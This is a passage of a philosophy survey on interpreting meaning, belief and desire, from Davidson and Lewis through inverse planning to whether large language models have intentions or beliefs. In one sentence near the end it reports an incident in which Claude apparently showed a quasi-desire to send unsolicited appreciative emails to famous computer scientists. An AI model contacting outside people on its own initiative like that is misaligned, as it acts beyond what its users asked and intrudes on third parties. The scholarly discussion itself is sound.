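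David Lewis posed a more ambitious problem in *Radical Interpretation*, a paper that began, according to Stalnaker, as a response to Davidson. Lewis (1974) supposes that we know all the physical facts about a man called Karl, including the mass and charge of every particle in his body, his history, and what causes what. We have to work out from these facts what he believes, what he wants and what his words mean. Lewis preferred to do it in this order:

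1. Use Karl's behaviour and the evidence he has met in his life to find beliefs and desires that it would be reasonable for him to have and that make sense of what he does.
2. Use these, particularly the ones that concern speech, to find out what his words mean.
3. Put the two together to find out how he would express his beliefs and desires in his own language.

Lewis's order suits Harold, who hasn't spoken. A further question is whether the best interpretation of Karl also makes it true that he has the beliefs it attributes to him, as *interpretationists* hold.

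### Charity, humanity and mistakes

An interpreter can follow the principle of charity and still attribute false beliefs to people. Neil Wilson, who named the principle in 1959, imagined a man who says that Caesar conquered Gaul, crossed the Rubicon, was murdered on the Ides of March and married Boadicea. Wilson advised taking "Caesar" to mean whichever person makes the most of these statements true. That person is Julius Caesar, who died about a century before Boadicea's revolt, so the interpreter still has to attribute one false belief to the man.

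Choosing the interpretation that makes more of a speaker's statements true can also give the wrong answer. In *Reference, Meaning, and Belief* (1973), Richard Grandy imagined that Paul arrives at a party and says, "The man with a martini is a philosopher." The man in front of Paul is drinking water from a martini glass and isn't a philosopher. Another man, who is a philosopher, is drinking a martini in the garden, where Paul hasn't been. If we take Paul to mean the man in the garden, his remark is true, but we can't explain how he came to believe it. Grandy thought it better to attribute a mistake we can explain than a true belief we can't.

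His *principle of humanity* tells interpreters to suppose that an agent's beliefs and desires are related to one another, and to the world, much as their own are. The interpreter asks what she would believe if she had seen only what Paul has seen. Humanity and charity usually agree, because people with a good view of something mostly form true beliefs about it. But charity, understood as a preference for true beliefs, gives us a reason to think Harold knows the library is closed, which makes it hard to see why he pulled at the door. Humanity lets us suppose that he forgot what day it was, as anyone might.

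The difference is smaller if we state the principle of charity carefully. Davidson sometimes told interpreters to maximise agreement between themselves and the speaker, but the encyclopedia article calls this misleading. An interpreter should attribute a belief she considers false when her knowledge of the speaker makes that more reasonable. Lewis similarly asked what Karl ought to believe given his own evidence, which may have misled him. Both versions allow an interpreter to conclude that Paul is wrong about the martini.

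The principle of humanity goes wrong when the agent isn't much like the interpreter. A beginner who watches a grandmaster give away her queen may ask why he would do that himself, and conclude that she has blundered. He should give more weight to what he knows about grandmasters.

On an older view, charity is a presumption that evidence can defeat. The German philosopher Georg Friedrich Meier wrote in 1757 that a fair interpreter accepts the meaning that best fits the author's perfections until somebody proves otherwise. In terms of probability, the interpreter gives sensible readings a high prior, as the translator did with "castle". Evidence such as Paul's view of the room or Harold's tug at the door can outweigh that prior.

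Davidson thought that a creature had to be largely rational to have thoughts at all, so if we couldn't find enough consistency in someone's behaviour, there would be nothing to interpret. Lewis gave a good test case from his own life in *Logic for Equivocators* (1982). He used to believe that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the railway nearby ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. An interpreter who insisted on perfect consistency would have to deny that he held one of these beliefs, and would then be surprised when he acted on it. Lewis thought he had used different beliefs in different situations and never brought them all together.

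Davidson could accept this, because Lewis was consistent about most other things. A man delirious with fever is a harder case. He begs for water and pours it on the floor, then tries to leave the room through the wardrobe. If nothing he could believe and want makes much sense of what he does, Davidson's view implies that he may not have any beliefs or desires at the time. If consistency is only a presumption, we can say instead that we don't know what he believes.

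The more cautious conclusion seems better, and a later remark by Lewis helps explain why. In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, Lewis (1983) admitted that he had stated his problem too individualistically, as if Karl were the only creature of his kind. If we also consider how beliefs work in other people, we might find that the delirious man is in the state that normally goes with believing his wife is in the room, even though he isn't acting on it.

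In *Radical interpretation and epistemology*, McGinn argues that Davidson's principle of charity has an absurd consequence. If nobody could have beliefs unless most of them were true, we couldn't even raise the traditional worry that we might be wrong about the whole external world. His argument threatens charity as a condition for having beliefs, but not as a presumption, because we can presume that people are mostly right while admitting that they might all be wrong. McGinn would rather have interpreters work out what somebody perceives before they attribute any beliefs. That is a good way to approach Paul, who can see a martini glass but not the garden.

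### Inverse planning

Psychologists have turned this sort of reasoning into a calculation. If we know somebody's goal and surroundings, we can predict roughly what she will do by asking which actions would achieve the goal efficiently. *Inverse planning* works backwards from the actions to the goal, using Bayes' rule:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". This is the same calculation the translator made for *Schloss*, except that a theory of rational choice supplies the likelihoods, which she had to guess.

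Some earlier computer models asked whether an action was logically necessary or sufficient for achieving a goal, which is close to the standard of deductive confirmation. But people take wrong turnings and change their minds, so they often do things that don't follow from their goals. Models of inverse planning therefore usually assume *noisy* choice, in which better actions are more probable but worse ones remain possible:

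P(action | goal) = e^(β × value of the action) ÷ the sum of e^(β × value) for every available action

The value of an action is how good it is for someone with that goal, and *e* is about 2.718. The number β (beta) measures how reliably the agent chooses well. If β is zero, she chooses at random, and if it is very large, she almost always takes the best action.

Suppose Nadia comes to a fork in a park. She is going either to the pond, where 70% of walkers go, or to the kiosk. Each minute of walking lowers a path's value by one, and β is 1.

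| Destination | Prior | Minutes by the left path | Minutes by the right path | Probability of going left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kiosk | 0.3 | 3 | 4 | 0.73 |
| Pond | 0.7 | 5 | 3 | 0.12 |

Nadia goes left. Multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives about 0.22 for the kiosk and 0.08 for the pond, so the probability that she is going to the kiosk rises from 0.3 to 0.72. If we thought she chose her routes more carefully and set β to 2, the probability would rise to 0.95. If we thought she chose at random, it would stay at 0.3. So her turn is evidence of her goal only to the extent that we think she is trying to reach it efficiently.

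We have also assumed that Nadia knows the park. If a prankster had turned the signpost round, she might go left because she wanted to reach the pond. To allow for this, we replace "goal" in Bayes' rule with a pair consisting of a belief and a goal:

P(belief, goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | belief, goal) × P(belief, goal)

### Infants, aliens and lunch

Even infants seem to expect agents to act efficiently. In *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age*, György Gergely and colleagues (1995) repeatedly showed one-year-olds an animation in which a small circle jumped over a barrier to reach a large one. With the barrier gone, the small circle sometimes went straight to the large one, which the infants had never seen it do, and sometimes made the familiar jump over nothing. The infants looked longer at the jump, as if it surprised them. Infants who had first watched the circle make the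 same jump when the barrier wasn't in its way showed no such preference.

Gergely and colleagues proposed that an infant needs to relate only the action, the goal and the obstacles in the scene. Given any two, she can infer something about the third. They did not conclude that infants attribute beliefs. By the age of five, according to Liu and Spelke (2016), children do attribute beliefs and desires, and assume that people plan their actions to get the best result.

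In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) compared the calculation with adults' judgements. They told 16 participants that the dots moving through a simple maze were intelligent aliens, each heading for one of three marked places. The animation stopped before the alien arrived, and participants rated how likely each place was to be its goal. In some mazes, the alien went round a wall that had a gap in it. Participants then thought it less likely to be heading for a place it could have reached sooner through the gap. They inferred much less from the same path round a solid wall, because the alien had no choice.

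In a second experiment, another 16 people saw a longer stretch of the path and judged what the alien had been heading for at an earlier point. In a third, 23 people watched an alien make one or more journeys and predicted which of two routes it would take from a new starting place. The researchers compared these judgements with three versions of inverse planning and a simple rule that the goal is probably whatever the alien has just moved towards. The table gives the correlations with people's average judgements, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no match.

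| Model | Current goal | Earlier goal | Next journey |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Goal can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Goal can include a stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Latest heading only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The simple rule did almost as well as the best model in the first experiment, because anyone on the way to a place usually moves towards it. The rule failed when the latest steps fitted two places equally well, because it didn't take earlier steps into account. Participants still favoured the place that fitted the alien's whole route.

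The third experiment is also relevant to a problem with Ng and Mooney's measure of coherence, which gave higher scores to fanciful additions such as the lovesick examiner. Any bend in someone's walk home can be explained by supposing that she meant to stop there. Inverse planning gives a goal with an extra stop a lower prior because it is more complicated, so one small bend isn't enough to justify it. If she goes well out of her way to pass through the same spot from several starting points, the evidence does justify adding the stop. The participants' predictions followed the same pattern.

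These correlations are impressive, but no single version of inverse planning was best in all three experiments, and the researchers fitted β and similar parameters to people's answers. They also told participants that the dots were intelligent, so nobody had to decide whether the dots had goals. A high correlation shows only that the model's answers match people's. It can't show that people were right about what the alien wanted, because the alien was fictional.

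In *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017) added beliefs to the model. In their example, a student leaves his office to buy lunch from a Korean, a Lebanese or a Mexican food truck. The campus has only two parking spaces for trucks. He can see the Korean truck in the nearer space, but a building hides the other space. He walks past the Korean truck and looks round the corner. So far, he might want Lebanese food and expect to find the Lebanese truck, or want Mexican food and expect to find the Mexican one. He sees the Lebanese truck, turns round and goes back to the Korean one.

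The 16 participants judged that he liked Mexican food best and Lebanese food least, and that he had expected to find the Mexican truck. His turning back made it possible to tell the two explanations apart. It also showed that he wanted something that was nowhere on campus, which nobody could have discovered from where he ended up.

The model calculates what the student can see at each step, how this should change his beliefs, and how probable his walk would be for each combination of beliefs and desires. The researchers tested it on 73 such scenarios, comparing it with versions that had parts removed and with a rule that used only the student's movements.

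| Model | Correlation for desires | Correlation for beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Student always knows where the trucks are | 0.72 | −0.02 |
| Walking costs no effort | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Movements only | 0.62 | 0.77 |

The movement rule and the full model matched people's judgements about beliefs about equally well, so those judgements alone are weak evidence that people reason as the model describes. The rule did much worse on desires. It also did worse in a second experiment, in which participants knew which food the student preferred but had to infer from his route where the hidden food carts were. In that experiment, the full model's correlation with participants' judgements was 0.91 and the movement rule's was 0.61.

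The researchers left five other scenarios out of this analysis because no combination of beliefs and desires would have made the student's route rational. Baker and colleagues included such routes in the 2011 version of the study, where the routes accounted for most of the largest disagreements between the model and the participants. People can form a view about somebody who takes a pointless detour, but a model that assumes nearly rational planning can explain the detour as little more than noise.

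### The perfectly anti-rational agent

So far, every inference from behaviour has assumed that agents tend to choose what serves their goals. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what we could learn without that assumption. The question interested them because some researchers hope machines will learn what people want by watching them.

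Armstrong and Mindermann divide an agent into a *reward function*, which describes what it wants, and a *planner*, which turns those wants into actions and includes all the agent's biases and weaknesses. They suppose that the observer already knows exactly what the agent would do in every possible situation, but even this doesn't reveal what the agent wants.

Suppose that Ada always chooses tea over coffee. The obvious explanation is that she prefers tea and chooses what she prefers. But she might prefer coffee and always choose the worst option:

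| | Value of tea | Value of coffee | Rule | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational Ada | 1 | 0 | Take the highest value | Tea |
| Anti-rational Ada | −1 | 0 | Take the lowest value | Tea |

The same trick works for everything else she does. If we reverse all of an agent's preferences and also reverse its way of choosing, the two changes cancel out. We can write *p* for the planner, *R* for the reward function and *p*(*R*) for the resulting behaviour. The reversed planner, −*p*, does with any reward function what *p* would do with the opposite one:

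−*p*(*R*) = *p*(−*R*)

If we give the reversed planner the reversed reward function, we get the original behaviour:

−*p*(−*R*) = *p*(−(−*R*)) = *p*(*R*)

This argument does not require *p* to be rational. If Ada is forgetful and easily tempted, there is still an opposite Ada who behaves exactly the same way. More generally, any preferences fit any behaviour, since the agent's planner might ignore its preferences.

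Nadia's walk shows how much the inference depends on the assumed planner. If we set β to −1, so that she tends to take the slower path, her turn to the left lowers the probability of the kiosk from 0.3 to 0.12 instead of raising it to 0.72.

The principle that we should prefer simpler hypotheses, often called *Occam's razor*, gives little reason to reject the anti-rational Ada on Armstrong and Mindermann's measure of simplicity. They measure it by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce the planner and the reward function. Reversing both makes that program hardly any longer, because putting in the minus signs takes only a few extra instructions.

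Some absurd descriptions are also about as simple as a description of the agent can be:

- The agent wants nothing, and just behaves as it does.
- In every situation, the agent wants to do exactly what it does.
- In every situation, the agent wants *not* to do what it does, and always chooses what it wants least.

Any description that fits the agent has to contain enough information to produce its behaviour, and the absurd descriptions contain almost nothing else. A sensible description of a person also has to distinguish her mistakes from her preferences and record, for example, how much an irrelevant number affects what she will pay for chocolate. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore think the sensible description is more complex than the absurd ones.

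They argue for this last claim but don't prove it. The length of a program also depends on the programming language. Somebody could design a language in which the sensible description was very short, but only by already knowing which description was sensible. Even if the sensible description were the simplest, the description of the opposite Ada would be almost as simple, so a preference for simplicity would give us very little reason to serve Ada tea.

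### Assumptions and other evidence

Armstrong and Mindermann leave open the possibility of knowing what people want. They point out that people often agree about one another's preferences and mistakes, so people must share some assumptions beyond simplicity. They call these *normative assumptions* because the assumptions concern what counts as roughly rational as well as what people are likely to want. Charity and humanity are assumptions of this kind, and either would rule out the anti-rational Ada.

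Human mistakes follow patterns, so assuming that people are roughly rational isn't enough. Suppose a man trying to give up smoking buys cigarettes every evening on his way home. A model with noisy choice treats mistakes as random, so after a week or two it will infer that he simply wants to smoke. Owain Evans and colleagues instead allow for agents who give too much weight to immediate pleasures, and infer this weakness together with the agent's preferences. Under such a model, a longer route home that avoids the shop would be good evidence that the man wants to stop.

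People have some evidence for the shared assumptions besides behaviour. Ada knows that she likes tea and that she usually chooses things because she likes them. Other people have similar brains and grew up in similar ways, so it is reasonable for her to think that they usually choose what they like too. This argument from analogy gets weaker as the agent becomes less like her. Natural selection alone can't justify the assumptions, because it depends on what animals do, and the anti-rational Ada does exactly what the rational one does.

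Asking people what they want helps only if we already make some assumption of this sort. If the anti-rational Ada behaves like the rational one in every situation, she will also say that she loves tea. Her answer is one more piece of behaviour, and we can rely on it only if we assume that she is sincere.

Evidence about how an agent reaches its decisions could reveal more about its beliefs and goals. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker with Bob. She has a very strong hand, but Bob is betting as if his is stronger. She can fold, or she can call, in which case they compare hands and the winner takes the money. She calls. Perhaps she wants the money and has worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or perhaps she wants to charm Bob by letting him win, and has concluded from his confidence that he will.

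If Alice were a computer program, we could look at the code. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards, and calls if it is more than a half. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour, and calls if it is *less* than a half. The two programs make the same choice in this hand, but the code shows which Alice wants the money. Lewis's interpreter has similar evidence, because he knows everything about Karl's physical make-up as well as how Karl would behave. Armstrong and Mindermann's result therefore doesn't show that Lewis's problem is insoluble.

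They warn, however, that the code reveals what Alice wants only if the number labelled as her chance of winning really represents that chance. A programmer can mislabel a number, and a brain has no labels, so we would have to interpret the parts of Alice's brain before we could use them to interpret Alice.

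## What would make it true that an AI system means, believes or wants something

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether any mammals can fly, and it outputs, "Yes, a bat is a mammal and it has the ability to fly." Readers will take "bat" to mean the animal, since the other meaning would make the sentence false and irrelevant. Sita's friends reasoned in much the same way about the bat in the window, but they were wrong because she intended the other meaning. What could make the chatbot's readers right or wrong?

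Hattiangadi and Schoubye, who devised both examples, think that nothing could. A chatbot runs on a *large language model*, a program that has learned from an enormous quantity of text to predict what comes next. Their argument is short:

1. An utterance has a literal meaning only if certain intentions lie behind it.
2. Language models don't have those intentions.
3. Therefore their outputs have no literal meaning.

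Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that a chatbot's outputs are useful, and call what readers get from them *ersatz meaning*. Readers pretend that a competent speaker produced the words and choose the reading that would teach them most. They can learn from a chatbot's sentence that bats fly, but on this view no reading of the sentence is the correct one.

### Why meaning might need intentions

Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the first premise with examples that have several readings, such as "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses." Most people will picture Maya wearing the glasses. But if we know that Sita can't see far without her red glasses, we will probably picture Sita wearing them. Similarly, if Malik is five years old and 130 centimetres tall, he is tall for his age but short for a human being, so whether "Malik is quite tall" is true depends on which comparison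 the speaker has in mind.

These examples don't establish the premise, because if nothing settles which of two meanings a sentence has, we could call it ambiguous rather than meaningless. Hattiangadi and Schoubye therefore add the more general argument that marks and sounds mean nothing in themselves, and that the same marks could belong to infinitely many possible languages. They think a speaker uses one of these languages rather than another only because of her beliefs and intentions.

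On this view, the intention to follow a convention can be implicit, so people don't have to consciously decide to follow one whenever they speak. For example, Sita has one concept for the bat that is an animal and another for the bat used in sports. If a thought containing the first concept leads her to say "bat", she means the animal.

### Borrowed meaning

Perhaps words can get their meaning from the community that uses them. In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) imagine some ants whose trail in the sand happens to spell "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Luke, a student, texts the same words to a friend, having just read them in a very short article and knowing nothing else about Peano. Gödel, not Peano, proved this, so Luke has said something false about Peano, while the ants have said nothing.

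Mandelkern and Linzen think the difference is that Luke belongs to a community whose use of the name "Peano" goes back to Peano. It can't be that Luke knows who Peano was, because his only substantial belief about Peano is true of Gödel instead. On this *externalist* account, what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head. A language model learns the name from text with the same history. If the model counts as part of the community, its word "Peano" refers to Peano, even if the model has nothing in mind. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether the model counts.

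Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept externalism but reply that borrowing a meaning requires an intention. They cite Saul Kripke's example of a man who hears the name "Napoleon" and decides to give it to his pet aardvark. He learned the name from people who used it for the emperor, but he isn't talking about the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen allow that borrowing may require a very light intention, like the one a small child has when she uses words as other people do. But an intention to follow the community doesn't determine whether a speaker means the animal or the piece of sports equipment by "bat", because the community uses the word for both.

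In *Making AI Intelligible* (2021), Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever explain reference without appealing to intentions. They propose that a system's word can refer to the main source of the information the system associates with it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that millions of people are called Muhammad. If most of the training text containing the name concerned a famous boxer, then on this proposal a chatbot that told a customer called Muhammad his credit score would be referring to the boxer. This is a good objection to giving each name a single source, but it is weaker if we look for the source of the information in the particular conversation, which is presumably the customer's bank records.

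Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree that a machine can produce meaningful text without having intentions of its own. A photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* is meaningful because Carson had intentions and the copier preserved her text. This raises the question of whether a language model also preserves meaning when it writes sentences that nobody has written before.

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, argue that new text produced by a program can get its meaning from the text the program draws on. They imagine a simple program that replaces the names in a sentence with other names. Given "Shakespeare was born in 1564", it might produce "Plato was born in 1564". The new sentence is false but meaningful, because its words come from meaningful text and the program reliably preserves the grammar that joins them. Modern models do something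 similar on a larger scale. They produce text that people can understand because they learned from such text, and they would produce gibberish if trained on gibberish.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye respond by imagining a community whose language has the same grammar and statistical patterns as English but wildly different meanings. A model trained on that language would produce the same strings as one trained on English, so it can't be responding to meaning. But a photocopier would also produce the same marks whichever language was on the page, and they think its copies are meaningful. They can reply that a copier, unlike a model, leaves the text unchanged. That is true, but the sentence about Plato suggests that a machine can alter a text without making it meaningless.

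### New names for old revolutionaries

Lederman and Mahowald also describe a case that borrowing doesn't easily explain. They asked GPT-4 to choose a real historical figure, invent a new name for that person and give some facts. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who served on the Committee of Public Safety during the French Revolution and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but if nobody has used it for him before, there is no earlier reference to borrow. A model could also draw a picture out of typed characters and name its parts, which didn't exist until the model drew them.

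Lederman and Mahowald consider four groups of people whose intentions might give the name its reference:

- **The people who rated the model's answers during training.** But models that haven't had this training can probably do the same task.
- **The model's makers.** The maker of a thermometer intends its readings to refer to temperatures, including ones nobody has thought about. But one team might build a model as a chatbot and another might build the same model only to measure how probable sentences are. It would be odd if only the first model's names referred to anything.
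- **The user.** But a random process could have generated the same request.
- **The reader.** Lederman and Mahowald find this the most promising option, but it seems too generous. If a species of frog evolved to croak something like "rain" only on nights before rain, people could learn about the weather from it, but the frogs wouldn't be speaking English.

Luke's text message counts against another suggestion, that "Marion Starlight" is just short for the surrounding description, whose words all have borrowed meanings. If the model had added that Starlight was born in Paris, we would naturally say it was wrong about Robespierre, who was born in Arras, not that it was describing nobody. A looser theory, which requires only most of the description to fit, could survive this objection.

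On a standard theory, whoever introduces a name must intend it to refer to a particular thing. If language models have intentions, a name that a model invents, such as "Marion Starlight", is no more puzzling than one that a person invents. Lederman and Mahowald therefore treat such cases as some evidence that models have beliefs, desires and intentions. The evidence is fairly weak because it depends on the judgement that the new names refer. Someone who already thinks that a chatbot's ordinary words, such as "bat", mean nothing will readily reject that judgement.

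### Could a model have the right intentions?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye give several reasons for their second premise. A model splits text into *tokens*, which are often fragments of words, and represents each token as a *vector*, a list of numbers. It has only one vector for "bat", whichever kind of bat the text is about. It learns only to predict tokens, so any implicit intentions it has are intentions to predict tokens. It also works nothing like a human speaker. If we ask Sita how to get from Jackson Heights to New York University, she remembers which train goes there and wants to tell us, whereas the model calculates which tokens are likely to come next.

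The point about vectors holds only for the first stage of processing. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) explain in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that each layer of the model updates a token's vector with information from earlier tokens. The vector for "bat" will therefore be different after a question about flying mammals than after one about cricket. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also argue, correctly, that vectors could stand for all sorts of things and don't come with an interpretation, but brain cells don't come with one either.

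The point about training doesn't settle the matter, because what a system was trained to do is different from how it does it. Goldstein and Levinstein note that a system could predict the words of a physics textbook better if it represented some physics. Similarly, natural selection favoured humans who reproduced, but Sita still has intentions about trains. The description of the model's calculations doesn't settle the matter either, because we could also describe Sita's neurons without mentioning trains, and she would still have intentions about them.

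Cappelen and Dever now defend the much bolder view that ChatGPT is a complete linguistic and cognitive agent (*Going Whole Hog*, 2025). According to Goldstein and Levinstein's summary, they reason that ChatGPT has beliefs and desires because it can answer questions and make suggestions. But Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that its outputs are answers, so they would say that this reasoning assumes what it is supposed to prove. To make progress, we need to know what it is to have a belief or an intention.

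### Interpretationism

According to *interpretationism*, having beliefs and desires is nothing more than behaving in ways that they would explain well. Davidson held a version of this view, and so did Daniel Dennett, who called the method of attribution the *intentional stance*. It works like this:

1. Treat the system as a rational agent.
2. Work out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world and its purpose.
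3. Work out what it ought to want on the same basis.
4. Predict that it will act to get what it wants in the light of what it believes.

Anyone can use this method to attribute beliefs and desires to a system as a convenient fiction. Interpretationists add that when the method works well enough, the system really has those beliefs and desires, and that there is no further fact for the interpreter to be right about.

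The first step also rules out Armstrong and Mindermann's anti-rational Ada, who always chooses what she wants least, because the interpreter starts by assuming that she is rational. For Davidson and Dennett, attributing desires to someone partly consists in assuming that they are rational, so the assumption needs no separate evidence.

Lederman and Mahowald judge an attribution by whether it lets us make accurate predictions easily and in a wide range of circumstances. If we say that an apple falls because it wants to reach the ground, we still can't predict when it will want to, and gravity explains much more. If we say that a woman buys coffee because she wants some, we can also predict that she won't want more after several cups and may well be back tomorrow. Atomic physics would in principle be more accurate, but nobody could use it to predict when she will next want a coffee.

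Interpretationists think that language models are more like the woman than the apple. If we tell a model that Lu is a professor of French history and ask about Lu, it may reply that Lu teaches students and reads French. We can easily predict this by supposing that the model believes Lu is a professor, but we could hardly predict it from the model's billions of numerical weights. The method can work even when a model makes things up. If it says without evidence that Lu teaches at Harvard, we can predict that it will put Lu's office in Cambridge. But if it contradicted itself about everything, we could predict nothing by attributing beliefs to it, and interpretationists would deny that it had any.

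### Block's machine

The main objection to interpretationism is that a machine could be interpretable as having beliefs and desires without having any. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined programmers who write down every sensible conversation that could take place in an hour. When somebody types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and prints the next line. When the person types again, the machine finds one that begins with all three lines, and so on. It could talk as sensibly as a person for the whole hour, but Block thought it had the intelligence of a toaster, because the programmers had done all the thinking in advance.

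Lederman and Mahowald discuss a similar worry about ELIZA, a simple chatbot of the 1960s. They argue that even if ELIZA fooled somebody for an hour, it wouldn't have beliefs, because we could predict its mistakes better by treating it as a lookup table. This seems right about ELIZA, but Block's machine doesn't make such mistakes. To predict its next line from the table, we would have to search more conversations than there are atoms in the universe, whereas we could far more easily ask what a sensible person would believe and say. By Lederman and Mahowald's three standards, the machine seems to have beliefs.

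An interpretationist could point out that the machine can't respond after an hour, so the attributions apply to a narrower range of circumstances than they would for a person. But we can imagine a table that covers eighty years. She could instead accept that the machine has beliefs, and say this sounds absurd only because we associate beliefs with intelligence or consciousness. This position is consistent, though many people will take it as a reason to reject her theory.

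A more modest reply is that nobody could build the machine. Any real system that talks this well must generate its replies from something far more compact than a list of them. So being interpretable could be good evidence that a real system has beliefs, even if having beliefs doesn't consist in being interpretable. Someone who replies this way can reasonably use the intentional stance as a method, but has to give up interpretationism as a definition of belief.

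### The charge of over-ascription

DeVita (2026), in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, objects to the vocabulary of the intentional stance, under which a robot vacuum cleaner wants to clean the flat and the chess computer Deep Blue knows how to play chess. DeVita thinks words like "want" and "know" imply the psychology of living things, which these machines lack, so the explanations may predict behaviour while misdescribing what is going on.

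Interpretationists can agree about the vacuum cleaner if a description of its sensors and program predicts its movements just as easily, and also predicts that it will get stuck on the rug. Deep Blue is a harder case, because its opponent can do little to predict its moves except ask what a good player would do. But interpretationists deny that "know" implies a brain like ours. Lederman and Mahowald point out that aliens with quite different insides could have beliefs. People also attribute beliefs to fish and spiders without supposing that they have much of a mental life.

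DeVita proposes a neutral vocabulary. In a "K-state", the counterpart of knowing, a system takes a query, finds the relevant part of its stored information and produces an output. A "B-state", like a belief, adds an estimate of certainty between 0 and 1. A "D-state", like a desire, ranks the possible outputs relative to some goal. These terms avoid some misleading associations, but they don't make the test for attributing such states stricter. Block's machine, for example, is in a K-state whenever it prints a line. The definition of a D-state also relies on the idea of a goal, which is much of what we wanted to understand.

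### Looking inside

*Representationalists* such as Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske hold that a belief is an internal state with the right content and the right causal role. To believe that it is raining, a system must have a state that represents rain and helps to produce its behaviour in the way beliefs do. Goldstein and Levinstein collect five conditions that philosophers have placed on representation:

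- The state carries information about the thing it represents.
- It helps to cause the system's behaviour.
- The system reasons with it in roughly the ways people reason.
- Its structure mirrors the structure of what it represents.
- It arose through a process of selection, such as evolution or training.

Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models have states that meet all five criteria for representation. To count as a belief, a representation must also combine with desires to guide action, and they are undecided about whether this happens in models. Their main worry is that a slight change in a question can produce very different behaviour. Models that write software carry out long plans, but their goals come from a user's instructions, and several stages of training may have left them with a mix of tendencies instead of one set of desires.

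Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, illustrate the difference between the two views with a user who tells a model something personal, which the model refers to later. Suppose she says she can't eat peanuts, and every recipe the model then suggests is free of them. An interpretationist can say at once that the model believes she can't eat peanuts. A representationalist may suspect the same, but wants to find a state inside the model that represents this fact and influences the recipes.

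Block's machine could produce the same recipes by printing stored lines. It has no internal representation of the user's diet that guides one suggestion after another, so a representationalist would deny that it believes she can't eat peanuts. The views can also disagree about a model that has a clear internal representation of her diet, which usually makes its recipes suitable, but whose other behaviour is so erratic that attributing beliefs and desires to it predicts very little. A representationalist could say that this model believes she can't eat peanuts and has trouble acting on its beliefs, while an interpretationist would say that it has no beliefs.

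Goldstein and Levinstein expect representationalists to find it easier to settle whether models have beliefs, because researchers can inspect every number inside a model. This is an advantage over studying brains. But as with Alice's poker program, someone still has to decide what the numbers represent, partly by observing how the system behaves.

### Quasi-beliefs

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, David Chalmers (2025) avoids the dispute by introducing new terms. A system has a *quasi-belief* that it is raining if we can interpret it, from its behaviour, as believing that it is raining. It has a *quasi-desire* for something if we can interpret it as wanting that thing. Interpretationists use the same test as a theory of belief, but Chalmers uses it only to define the new terms, which leaves open whether quasi-beliefs are real beliefs.

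Attributing quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires is useful for people who need to predict what a system will do. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025) mentions an incident in which the model Claude seemed to have a quasi-desire to send appreciative emails to famous computer scientists. The recipients could discuss how to prevent such emails without first agreeing on what a desire is. Block's machine also has quasi-beliefs, which is no objection because the concept was never meant to be hard to satisfy.

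DeVita complains that explanations citing quasi-beliefs are hollow, because they describe a system only as behaving *as if* it believed something and may miss interesting states inside it. They would be hollow as a complete account of how the system works. But a quasi-belief can still be the right thing to cite when we want to predict what the system will do next, and citing it doesn't stop anyone from examining the system's internal states.

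### Which thing is the interpreter interpreting?

Interpreters ask which reading fits what else an agent says and does, so they need to know which other words and acts belong to the same agent. With people this is usually obvious. But a language model may be taking part in thousands of conversations at once. If it favours a tax in one and opposes it in another, has somebody contradicted himself, or have two speakers disagreed? Beckmann and Butlin set out the candidates that Chalmers considers:

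| Candidate | What it is | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The abstract function that the design and weights define | It doesn't change during a conversation, and its behaviour varies wildly between conversations |
| Physical instance | Particular hardware running the model | Hardware in several states may share one conversation, and one processor may handle many conversations |
| Virtual instance | The model as it runs in one conversation, on whatever hardware | A company may switch to a different model partway through |
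| Thread | A series of virtual instances that take over the conversation from one another | It can be spread across several models as well as many machines |

Chalmers prefers the thread, because it lasts as long as the conversation. On this view, the two opinions about the tax belong to different quasi-agents and don't conflict. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest something similar as a reply to the worry about instability. One session might produce an agent that wants to win at chess, and another an agent that only wants to write poetry.

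We can make almost any behaviour look consistent by dividing it among enough agents, just as Wilson could have made every statement about Caesar true by supposing that the speaker meant a different man each time. Beckmann and Butlin therefore report a further condition from Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman, that interpreters shouldn't divide a system into too many agents. If a chatbot contradicts itself within one conversation, we should usually conclude that it is inconsistent, not that a new agent has appeared.

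Jonathan Birch thinks that nothing persists through a conversation and that the lasting speaker is an illusion, because each step begins from little more than the transcript. Beckmann and Butlin, who favour the virtual instance over the thread, reply that the model also carries forward a lot of information it computed at earlier steps. In one fairly small model, the 101st token draws on 64,000 separate channels of such information. But a fresh copy of the model could recompute all of it from the transcript, so Birch might answer that the transcript is still what connects the steps.

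### Consciousness and moral status

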